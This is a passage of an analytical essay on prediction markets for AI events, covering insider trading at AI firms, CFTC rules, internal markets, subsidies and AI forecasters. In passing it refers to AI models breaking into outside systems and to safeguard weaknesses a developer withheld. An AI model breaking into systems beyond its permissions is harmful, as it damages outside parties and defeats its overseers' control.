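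Each buy order multiplies the market's odds of a release by 55/45, so the price rises when buyers outnumber sellers. It rises faster when more of the traders are insiders, but ordinary traders then lose more.

| Insiders' share of traders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Ordinary trader's average loss per contract | Surplus of buy orders that takes the price from 50% past 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
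| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents | 11 |
| 20% | 60 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents | 6 |
| 40% | 70 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents | 3 |

Losses can drive ordinary traders out of the market, which increases the losses of those who stay. If half of the ordinary traders in the first row quit, the insiders' share rises from 10% to about 18%. The remaining ordinary traders then lose about nine cents a contract, and more of them quit. Once they have all left, the insiders have nobody to trade with and the price stops moving.

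The model also assumes that insiders trade as soon as they can. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that how fast private information enters prices depends heavily on how many people have it. The only person who knows a secret will buy in small amounts to avoid detection. If only one engineer has seen a test fail, her trades would therefore move the price slowly, even though her news may be what outsiders most need.

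### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. The company had investigated internally, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which describes WIRED's report. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff about its zero-tolerance policy in a memo, and a spokesperson said company rules forbid employees to use non-public information in outside financial markets. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

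Everything else in the case is inferred from trading records. Polymarket runs on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each wallet (an account identified by a string of characters) has bought, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious. The bets concerned the launches of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled the browser, trades worth more than $309,000 came from 13 new wallets, an average of about $24,000 each. Someone used another new wallet to bet on Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023, made over $16,000 and then stopped trading from it.

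The Altman bet is weak evidence of insider trading, because newspapers were reporting talks about his return within a day or so of his removal. The browser bets are more suspicious, since outsiders had no obvious reason to open so many accounts just then. But one person can open 13 wallets, and a rumor could have brought in 13 people who had never met anyone from OpenAI. All 13 wallets bet on the same event, so their success is much weaker evidence than correct bets on 13 separate events would be. Nobody has publicly linked any of the 60 wallets to the employee OpenAI fired.

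A search for new wallets with big wins will also find lucky ones. If 200 people each open a wallet and make a single bet at a fair price of 30 cents, about 60 will win, and each of those 60 will have a perfect record. To tell luck from knowledge, an analyst has to count the 140 losers too. Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in the subject. In January, it partnered with Polymarket to launch a product that flags trades that may resemble insider trading (Kirui, 2026, *Unusual Whales Extends Insider Radar to Prediction Markets*).

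The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* applies a more explicit test to Polymarket wallets. It looks for those that bet on very few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots, defined as bets of over $2,500 at 35 cents or less. The group found that these wallets, which it calls Orcas, earned an average return of 132%, while large frequent traders and automated accounts lost 1% or 2%. Most of that difference follows from the definition, because winning three-quarters of equal bets at 35 cents gives a return of 114%. The group also found that Orcas consistently bet first around major military events, which is better evidence of insider trading because the definition does not depend on timing.

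A similar suspicion had arisen two months before WIRED's report. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that a handful of accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

Even if all these traders were insiders, the public gained little from their trades. A few days' warning of GPT-5.2, or a few hours' warning of a browser launch, is too little for a rival to change its plans or a hospital to choose a different supplier. The ordinary traders on the other side lost as much as they would have if the news had been useful.

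### Later cases

The closest later case at an AI company is at Google and doesn't involve AI models. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, prosecutors allege that he used an internal tool to look up the most searched people of 2025 and bet on the results weeks before Google published them. One of his bets was on the singer D4vd, whom traders had given little chance.

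| Trader | Information | Reported sum | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Confidential company information | Not disclosed | Dismissal |
| Video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast | Probably unpublished details of videos | About $4,000 traded | Two-year ban and $20,000 fine from Kalshi, then dismissal |
| US special forces soldier | The raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Over $400,000 won | Arrest; he pleaded not guilty |
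| Michele Spagnuolo, Google | The most searched people of 2025 | $1.2 million won | Criminal charges and a civil suit |

The soldier and Spagnuolo were the first two Polymarket users to be prosecuted for insider trading. Kalshi itself punished the video editor. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi noticed his "near-perfect" success on contracts about MrBeast's videos and found out where he worked. Parisi reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* that an employee of the accounting firm KPMG has also been accused.

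Spagnuolo's case may depend partly on how secret the search data were. Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all* quotes the complaint's claim that Google gives access to "only a limited number of employees". But a Google spokesperson told CBS News that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees", though the spokesperson said the information was confidential. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that his lawyers have told the judge they are considering several defenses against the allegations, which it calls novel.

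### What companies tell their staff

Semafor reporters contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public relations agencies and hedge funds for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (5 March 2026), and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. Google had no comment. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, had recently updated its policy to ban employees from betting with confidential information, and then fired a worker who did so. United Airlines pointed to a general rule against using one's position for personal gain.

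More companies have followed. In July, The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* described new rules at several banks. Goldman Sachs bars staff from contracts on financial markets and on political events that could create a conflict of interest, but lets them bet on sport and entertainment. Bank of America restricts contracts on particular companies and on the economy. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported in November that Apple had set out its position in a filing. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found only a few large listed companies that had disclosed such policies, though older rules are often broad enough to cover event contracts.

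Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI has the clearest rule. After Spagnuolo was arrested, Google called his alleged bets a serious breach of its policies. Anthropic's best-known plans concern its shares. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, Anthropic was considering, before its stock market listing, making ordinary employees as well as executives sell their shares through plans fixed in advance, which leave them little control over timing. These plans would not stop an employee from betting on the date of the next Claude release.

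OpenAI bans the use of confidential information, so an OpenAI engineer could still bet that Google's next model will be late if her reasons come from public sources. A ban like Bank of America's on contracts about particular companies would stop her. An AI developer would find that kind of ban much easier to enforce than OpenAI's, but it would keep her general expertise out of market prices as well as her confidential information.

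### The law in December 2026

American law doesn't bar people from trading event contracts just because they know more than others. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and event contracts, relies on an anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, the rule does not expressly prohibit insider trading, and non-public information has always helped to set prices in futures markets. A grain company, for example, can trade on what it knows about its own grain inventory.

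Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) summarizes an advisory of 25 February in which the CFTC's enforcement staff warned that trading on confidential information can be fraud if it breaches a duty of trust, such as an employee's duty to their employer. The advisory also covers traders who can influence the event. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, as saying in March that "a myth has spread that insider trading is permissible" in prediction markets. The same month, the CFTC (2026) asked for public comments on possible new rules, with a section on inside information.

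If the offense is betraying the employer, an employer could presumably remove it by giving permission. A developer could also argue that it may trade on its own information, as the grain company does. This argument would help the developer in the previous section that backed its safety forecast by selling contracts on whether a review would find a break-in. But the developer can influence both the review and its own models, so the exchange might still forbid the trade. Few court decisions settle these questions. Another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, notes that Rule 180.1 is modeled on the main rule against fraud in share trading but is less developed.

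Regulators will soon be able to see more easily where traders work. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC finalized a rule on the data that exchanges must report about event contracts. The June proposal required exchanges to collect each trader's employer and occupation, according to Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Since 2017 exchanges had relied on letters in which CFTC staff promised not to enforce the ordinary reporting rules. CFTC chairman Michael Selig called those letters "band-aids for unworkable regulations", CNA reported. Some parts of the rule apply 60 days after official publication, some no earlier than 26 July 2027, and one a year after publication, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

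With this information, an exchange could search for OpenAI staff among the buyers of a contract on OpenAI's next release. It would not find an employee who traded through her brother or lied about where she worked, and the rule cannot be used to identify the owner of a wallet on an exchange outside American control. The rule might also discourage AI researchers who only want to bet on public information, because they would expect to be questioned about every good guess.

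Representatives Sean Casten and Ted Lieu introduced a bill on 20 November under which people could report fraud on prediction markets anonymously to the Justice Department and might be paid if their information led to successful enforcement, according to The Block's *Rep. Casten seeks to curb prediction market insider trading* (2026). The CFTC already has a whistleblower program, but The News International's *House Democrats propose crackdown on alleged fraud on platforms like Kalshi* says the new one would focus on crimes. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Casten is competing to chair the House Financial Services Committee, but the bill would still need the president's signature.

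The day before, the Senate passed a bill to ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war. Depending on its wording, such a law could ban contracts on the AI disasters people most want to foresee, such as an attack on a hospital that an AI system helped to plan.

### Trading as a form of whistleblowing

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders because insiders' bets provide a "signal". Polymarket now stresses that it prohibits insider trading and says it flagged Spagnuolo. But there is a serious argument for letting insiders trade, at least on matters of public safety.

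An ordinary whistleblower has to find a journalist or an official, hand over evidence and risk her career. An employee who trades on what she knows can buy a contract in a few minutes, and she earns money if she is right. Several colleagues can do the same without coordinating, and their employer cannot easily stop the price from rising. If an exchange had listed a contract on whether Google would admit to Gemini's break-ins, staff who knew of them could have raised the price months before the company admitted to them in September.

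Trading of this kind would also make breaking a promise more expensive. The developer that gains $500 million by skipping a test would expect to lose $600 million instead of $200 million if insiders' trades raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, so it would do better to run the test.

Such contracts can pay only on what becomes public. Suppose an engineer is certain that her company's model has broken into an outside system, but thinks there is only a 25% chance that anyone will reveal it this year. She has no reason to pay more than 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the break-in is revealed. A reader who sees a price of 25 cents cannot tell whether traders are sure of a break-in that the company will probably hide, or think there is a 25% chance of a break-in that it would report.

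A sudden price rise is also hard to interpret. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious incident. If it is, a burst of buying follows 60% of the time. If it isn't, rumors cause a similar burst 10% of the time. After seeing the burst, she should put the chance at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. That is reason enough to call the company, but a regulator could not block a release on that basis.

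Prices can also reveal things that should stay secret, such as the monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. If the price jumped on a contract about whether anyone will defeat a particular safeguard, attackers would learn where to look. Traders watch for such movements. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that large traders and automated accounts copied positions first taken by suspected insiders around the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Such copying spreads information faster, including information that should stay secret.

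The strongest objection is that employees would profit from bad news. Suppose the engineer spends $2,000 on 20,000 contracts at 10 cents each. Each contract pays $1 if the company discloses a break-in this year, in which case she gains $18,000. If she tells her manager at once, the company might fix the weakness before the model does any damage, and her contracts could become worthless. She therefore has a reason to buy slowly, say nothing and leave the weakness unfixed or, at worst, to cause the break-in herself.

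So far, suspected insiders have shown little interest in exposing safety risks. The suspicious trades around OpenAI concerned product launches and Altman's job, and Spagnuolo's alleged bets concerned celebrities. That may be because exchanges list so few safety contracts, and an insider could hardly have won much on Kalshi's thinly traded contract about safety pauses. An employee who wanted to warn the public would do better to go to a journalist or a regulator, because she could explain what was wrong.

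### Markets inside the company

A company can avoid most of these problems by running a prediction market for its own staff. Employees trade with their employer's permission, so they don't betray it, and the information stays inside the company. Managers can also ask about matters too sensitive for a public exchange, such as whether an outside tester will defeat an unreleased model's safeguards within a month.

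The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), in which the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a materials company they call Firm X. The market prices were more accurate than the forecasts of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Mean squared error, like the Brier score, averages squared errors, so the typical error was at most about 13% smaller (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). Cowgill and Zitzewitz had reasons to expect worse results, because such markets have few traders and weak rewards, and some employees may want to please their bosses or promote their own projects.

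The most notable flaw was at Google, where employees overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for the company. The errors generally shrank over time, as experienced and successful traders bet against them and less skilled ones dropped out. Optimism would be more dangerous in a market on AI safety. Suppose a developer would delay a model's release by a month if the chance of a successful attack were above 8%. If the true chance is 12% but the market estimate is 6%, the developer would release the model a month too soon. Staff whose wealth is mostly in company shares may be even more optimistic than Google's were.

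None of the three companies used its market to judge whether a product might be dangerous. Sales figures arrive every week, so traders quickly learn from their mistakes, but serious AI accidents are rare and would give them less feedback. A safety market would probably work best on frequent, checkable events, such as whether a test will finish on time or how many faults an outside reviewer will find.

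One suggestion from 2026 is that AI companies give their staff seed money to trade with. An engineer with little to spare could then trade on her judgment without risking her savings. Giving $500 each to 2,000 employees would cost $1 million, a small sum for a developer that loses $40 million from a month's delay. But if staff kept only their profits above $500, they could gain by betting at random. An employee who staked everything on a contract that was worth exactly 50 cents and sold at that price would double her money half the time, making $250 on average without knowing anything. If she kept her whole balance, win or lose, the same bet would gain her nothing on average, so she would have reason to trade only when she thought the price was wrong. The company could withhold the money from anyone who never trades.

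Small stakes would also reduce the temptation to profit from bad news. A company could bar employees from trading contracts on events they control, though the people running a safety test often know the most about it. A company that lets staff trade contracts for cash could also end up operating an unlicensed exchange. Google's internal market used play money and prizes.

A listed company also risks insider trading in its own shares. If an internal market shows a 70% chance that the next model will be three months late, everyone who can see the price knows something that shareholders don't, and selling shares on that knowledge could be illegal. Share-sale plans fixed in advance, like those Anthropic considered, would help because employees would choose their sale dates before seeing the price. Limiting the market to a few dozen people would also help, but it would leave out much of the knowledge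 the company wanted to collect.

The price could also embarrass the company later. If staff had put the chance of a serious failure at 20% and managers released the model anyway, a lawyer for the victims would show the jury that number, so some managers would rather not ask staff for a forecast. Regulators would want the record because it would show what staff believed before an accident. They could ask for the prices on a few standard questions written by an outside evaluator, so that the company could not choose only the flattering ones. A developer that won't let METR publish its internal test results might agree to this, since a figure of 20% would give a rival almost no help in building a better model.

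## Thin trading, long horizons and subsidies

People outside AI companies can also make a price more accurate by reading incident reports, testing a model or talking to its customers. They will do this only if they expect to earn more than the work costs them, and in most markets on AI they would not earn that much.

### Why a thin market stays wrong

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Supplier A withdraws its model from hospitals within a year. Sellers are asking 10 cents each for 300 contracts, 12 cents for another 300 and 15 cents for 400 more. An engineer suspects that the risk is higher than these prices imply, but she would need 20 hours to find out, and her time is worth $100 an hour. If she did the work and concluded that the chance was 25%, she could buy all 1,000 contracts for $126 and expect to collect $250. Her expected profit of $124 would be far less than the $2,000 her time is worth,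 so she doesn't investigate or trade, and the price stays the same.

Her answer would be worth much more to a customer. The hospital group in the first section would save $200,000 a year with the cheaper of two suppliers, but would lose $2 million if its supplier failed. If A is the cheaper supplier and has a 10% chance of failing, against 5% for its rival, the group should choose A. If A's chance is really 25%, the extra risk costs $400,000 a year on average, and the group would be $200,000 better off with the rival. The engineer cannot collect any of that $200,000, because her profit comes from the people who offered the 1,000 contracts, and they have no use for her research.

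Thin markets also tend to stay thin because, as Hanson explains in *Issues In Information Market Design*, people don't like to leave offers waiting. Suppose someone offers to sell at 10 cents and nobody accepts for a month. If bad news about Supplier A then makes the contract worth 40 cents, a buyer will take the offer before he can withdraw it, and he will lose 30 cents. If the news is good, nobody will buy and he will gain nothing. So traders make offers in markets that are already busy, where they expect quick takers. And if everyone except the engineer knows that they know nothing about Supplier A, nobody should accept her offers, so her information never reaches the price.

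### A market maker that always quotes a price

Hanson's solution is for whoever wants the answer to pay for it, by funding an automated market maker that will trade with anyone, including people who know more than it does. The standard version is his logarithmic market scoring rule, which he introduced in 2003. The program counts the Yes contracts it has sold, *y*, and the No contracts, *n*, and calculates

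*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

A trader who buys contracts pays the resulting increase in *C*. The price of a Yes contract at any moment is *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)), so the prices of Yes and No always add up to $1. The sponsor sets the liquidity by choosing *b*. With a larger *b*, people have to trade more to move the price.

Suppose *b* is $1,000. Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are zero, *C* is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693, and a contract on either side costs 50 cents. To raise the price of Yes to 80 cents, a trader has to buy 1,386 Yes contracts, because *e*^1.386 is 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. *C* is then 1,000 × ln 5, or $1,609, so she pays $916, an average of 66 cents a contract. If she is right that the chance is 80%, she expects to collect 0.8 × 1,386 = $1,109 and to gain $193. She has no reason to buy more, because the next contract would cost more than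 80 cents.

| Trader moves the price from 50% to | Yes contracts bought | Cost | Her expected profit if she is right | Sponsor's loss if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 405 | $223 | $20 | $182 |
| 80% | 1,386 | $916 | $193 | $470 |
| 95% | 2,944 | $2,303 | $495 | $642 |
| 99% | 4,595 | $3,912 | $637 | $683 |

The sponsor loses at most $693, however many people trade. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the general limit as *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. With the same *b*, a market on which of nine companies will have the best model could cost its sponsor up to $2,197.

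The rule pays each trader for improving on the current price. If she moves it from *q* to *p* and the event happens, she gains *b* × ln(*p*/*q*), which is *b* times the improvement in the log score. A trader who agrees with the price earns nothing, so she cannot profit by picking questions whose answers are nearly certain.

The sponsor still has to choose a *b* large enough to pay for research. If the engineer expects to move a price from 50% to either 80% or 20%, she needs a *b* of about $10,400 to earn back her $2,000, and the sponsor could lose up to $7,200. Paying for research on rare events costs far more. If the price of a disaster contract starts at 5% and she finds that the chance is 10%, a regulator might care a great deal, but with *b* at $1,000 she would expect to earn only $21 from the finding. For her to earn $2,000, *b* would have to be about $97,000, and the sponsor would lose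 up to $290,000 if the disaster happened. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making* proposes a rule that spreads the subsidy evenly over all price levels, in proportion to the value of the market maker's funds.

Some of the money also goes to people who contribute nothing. If a developer announces its new model when the price is 80 cents and *b* is $1,000, the first person to read the announcement can buy until the price reaches 99 cents and make $213. A sponsor can halt the market before the answer is due, but developers often make announcements without warning. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for people and AI systems together, suggests that a market on a release date could spread a fixed budget over the contract's life according to when evidence is likely to arrive.

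Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), an automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few traders, but once there are enough, they quote prices to each other and no subsidy is needed. The contracts on which company leads Arena have enough traders for an order book, while Kalshi's thinly traded contract on safety pauses needs a market maker.

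### Waiting years for a payout

A trader who knows that a price is wrong may still not correct it if she has to wait years for her money. Suppose a contract on some AI disaster before December 2030 trades at 10 cents, and the true chance is 2%. Someone who buys No at 90 cents expects to collect 98 cents four years later, a gain of 8.9%, or about 2.15% a year. If a safe bond pays 4%, she does better to buy the bond, and the price stays at five times the true chance.

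In general, with a bond rate *r* and *T* years to wait, a trader who puts the chance at *p* gains by betting against a price *c* only if

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *c*) > (1 + *r*)^*T*

The table shows how high the price of an event with a 2% chance can rise before anyone gains by betting against it, if the bond pays 4%. The last column assumes that the exchange pays 3.5% interest on the value of the position. Both columns ignore fees and risk.

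| Time until the contract settles | Price, no interest | Price, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 1 year | 5.8 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 2 years | 9.4 cents | 3.0 cents |
| 4 years | 16.2 cents | 4.1 cents |
| 10 years | 33.8 cents | 8.4 cents |

She might not have to wait the full four years. If the price fell to 4 cents within a year, she could sell her No contracts for 96 cents each and make 6.7%. But other people would first have to push the price down, and they face the same choice between No contracts and bonds. As a result, unlikely events look more likely than traders believe them to be, so a regulator who sees a price of 10 cents on a disaster in 2030 should not assume anybody puts the chance that high.

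Both large exchanges now pay interest on some positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250. At that rate, the No contracts at 90 cents would return about 5.4% a year, more than the bond, so traders would have a reason to correct the price. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in markets it selects. It says the aim is "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but the 13 eligible events it listed as of March 2026 were all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none was about AI.

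Either exchange can change its rate at any time, so someone who buys a contract for 2030 cannot count on the interest. Kalshi pays its highest rate, 7%, on a product unrelated to forecasting. It goes to people who hold certain perpetual futures, which are bets with no expiry date on the price of assets such as bitcoin and gold.

### Paying people to post orders

On an exchange with an order book, a sponsor can pay traders to leave offers open. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a program that pays them daily and aims to keep offers in place throughout a market's life. Polymarket Guide explains that each eligible market has a daily pot, and an order earns a share if it is large enough and close enough to the midpoint. DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi ran a similar program until 1 October 2026, offering between $10 and $1,000 a day for open orders in eligible markets.

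The reward has to make up for the risk of losses from sudden news. Suppose the reward pool is $30 a day and one trader supplies half of the qualifying orders, earning roughly $15 a day. She is offering to sell 1,000 Yes contracts at 42 cents when the developer announces its release and the contract becomes worth 95 cents. If someone buys them all before she can cancel, she loses $530, or about 35 days of rewards.

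A small project in 2023 tried subsidizing questions of public importance on Polymarket. Its organizers put $6,040 into six markets through a program that kept offers open on both sides. People traded $76,000 against those offers, and the organizers had lost about $4,400 by the time they reported, or about $1 for every $17 traded. One market, on whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea, caused two-thirds of the loss. The only question about AI was how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) GPT-4 had, and the project roughly broke even on the $305 it put into that market.

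The organizers had more trouble getting good questions listed. Polymarket came to prefer markets that would settle quickly and spread on social media, and it rejected some it had already agreed to list. It never listed the market on AI regulation that one organizer particularly wanted. The organizers thought larger subsidies would have given Polymarket more reason to list technical questions. They also concluded that a program that constantly quotes prices suits fast-moving news but loses too much money when the price jumps. For a slow question that needs research, they would rather have a trader offer to trade large amounts at regular intervals.

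In 2025 a Polymarket trader tried to raise $55,000 for AI questions, enough to pay $30 a day in rewards on each of ten markets for six months. Polymarket was then spending about $17,000 a day on rewards sitewide, and up to $5,000 a day on a single market. A market on whether AI would win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad got $5 a day. The trader expected $30 a day to increase liquidity greatly, with diminishing returns beyond that. He argued that sudden losses would be rare because the chance of an important AI event within a year seldom changes much from day to day. That may be true of a question about 2030, but a single announcement can settle a question about a model release. He also disclosed that he stood to profit from higher rewards. No results from the plan seem to have appeared.

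In 2026 the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh were still arguing for a first large sponsor of markets on what AI will do to jobs and wages. In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they propose that AI developers, other large technology companies and charitable donors pay for these markets. They want contracts on AI capabilities and on employment in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, with the employment contracts based on official American statistics. The employment contracts could help a student choose a career or a government decide whether to retrain bookkeepers. If traders expected rapid progress in capabilities but little change in employment, that would show they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

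The economists attribute the lack of such markets partly to the interest problem and partly to little demand for hedging, since few firms have yet tried to protect themselves against AI's effects on labor. A sponsor could put up its own money on both sides of a contract, but it would bear the losses when prices moved. The economists prefer that the sponsor pay traders to post good offers, with the traders risking their own money. They contrast this with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which paid economists to take part but in which participants lost almost nothing if they were wrong.

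Developers have the money and would learn much from such prices, but they would also have a say in which questions people traded. A developer that paid for ten markets on productivity and none on break-ins by its models would get useful forecasts and avoid embarrassing ones. Donors or a government agency could fund the markets that developers don't. A sponsor could instead run a forecasting contest, where it knows in advance what it will spend. Metaculus has offered $35,000 in prizes for forecasts of how AI will change jobs.

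### What a subsidy buys

Nobody knows how much a given subsidy improves accuracy, and Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh call the amount needed an open question. The 2023 project measured how much people traded but not whether the prices became more accurate. In Schwarz's data, more trading went with better accuracy only in the longest markets, the ones a sponsor would most want to help.

*The Market Is the Reward* simulated markets, gave each an overall score, and then replaced the parts of its design one at a time with ideal versions. The gain from each replacement depended on the order. Perfect liquidity raised the score by 0.37 when it came first and by nothing when it came last. Better information raised it by 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. If real markets behave this way, a sponsor with a thin market should spend first on liquidity, and then on research that gives traders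 useful information.

*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of professional market makers, so far tried only on invented data. The paper predicts that the clearest early gains will be lower trading costs, with smaller gains in forecast accuracy. A narrower gap between bid and ask helps traders at once, but prices become more accurate only if someone uses the cheaper trades to bring in new information.

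An exchange could test this by choosing at random which of its markets get rewards. Suppose Brier scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 would need about 250 subsidized markets and 250 without a subsidy. At $30 a day per subsidized market for six months, the rewards would cost about $1.4 million. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 with the same probability would take about 1,570 of each and cost $8.6 million. A donor with $55,000 could not afford either experiment, but Polymarket already pays rewards in many markets and could vary them at random for little extra money.

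### AI systems as cheap forecasters

The other way to fix a thin market is to make research cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. If research costs $5, a trader who expects to move a price from 50% to either 80% or 20% breaks even when *b* is $26, and the sponsor can lose at most $18 per question.

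This only works if the AI forecasts are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

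AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that the leading system, built by Cassi AI, was level with the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets and forecasting sites.

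The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this method compares improving AI systems with two-year-old human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

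A more serious problem for anyone hoping to replace thin markets is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters' entries with the prices they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On ForecastBench's scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

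Those basic models lack the tools that the best systems use to search for news, so their results understate how well AI can forecast without a market price. Metaculus provides a better test because it hides its professional forecasters' answers from the competing AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems lost to the professionals by 20 points a question. In the spring of 2026, according to Metaculus, it lost by 1.25 points on 99 questions, a gap that could easily be chance, and the summer gap was smaller. For questions that settle within a few months, a regulator can therefore get a forecast about as good as a professional team's without a market. Specialized systems are still the best, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind.

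The accuracy of AI forecasters is less certain over longer horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score their five-year forecasts. They also cannot read what a developer keeps secret, such as a safeguard's failure in testing.

### AI systems as traders

An AI that makes good forecasts can still lose money trading on them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each in January 2026 and let them trade on Kalshi without help for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where the same models began trading on 9 February, they lost an average of 1.1%. Models that did more research did no better.

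Thin trading may explain part of the losses. The models accepted existing offers, and the researchers valued open positions at the price they could be sold for immediately. If a model buys a contract at 40 cents when the best bid is 36, its account immediately shows a 10% loss. The models were also from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which several newer models have since overtaken.

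Later AI traders have made money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% from $100,000 between June and September 2026, and that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result could be luck. At fair prices, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about one in 55,000, whatever the strategy. Millions of Americans use the two big exchanges, so if enough of them bet that aggressively, a few would do as well by luck. A list of the developer's bets with the odds of each would be much better evidence of skill.

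In the Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate consumer prediction markets. If he is right, ordinary people may stop trading, as they would in a market full of insiders, and the AI systems would then have nobody to profit from. By making research cheaper, AI reduces the subsidy that a market needs but makes it harder for the market to survive without one.

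A sponsor may not need a market if it can buy a good forecast for a few dollars. If every trader is an AI system reading the same public sources, the sponsor could buy ten forecasts and take the median instead. A market adds something when traders know different things, as when an employee or a customer has seen a problem that nobody has written about. It also gives more weight to traders who have been right, although identifying them is very slow when contracts take four years to settle.

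### When the traders share a model

A crowd's forecast is accurate largely because its members' mistakes cancel out, but AI systems often make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model trade with each other on quiz questions, using Hanson's scoring rule with *b* set to $100. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. By the formula used earlier for correlated questions, ten such traders are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent ones. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. Forty copies did no better than ten.

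Begin and colleagues trace much of this to the stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. In one family of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Across models from different companies the correlation was 0.40, so ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The experiment used quiz questions about common misconceptions, on which similar models might be unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

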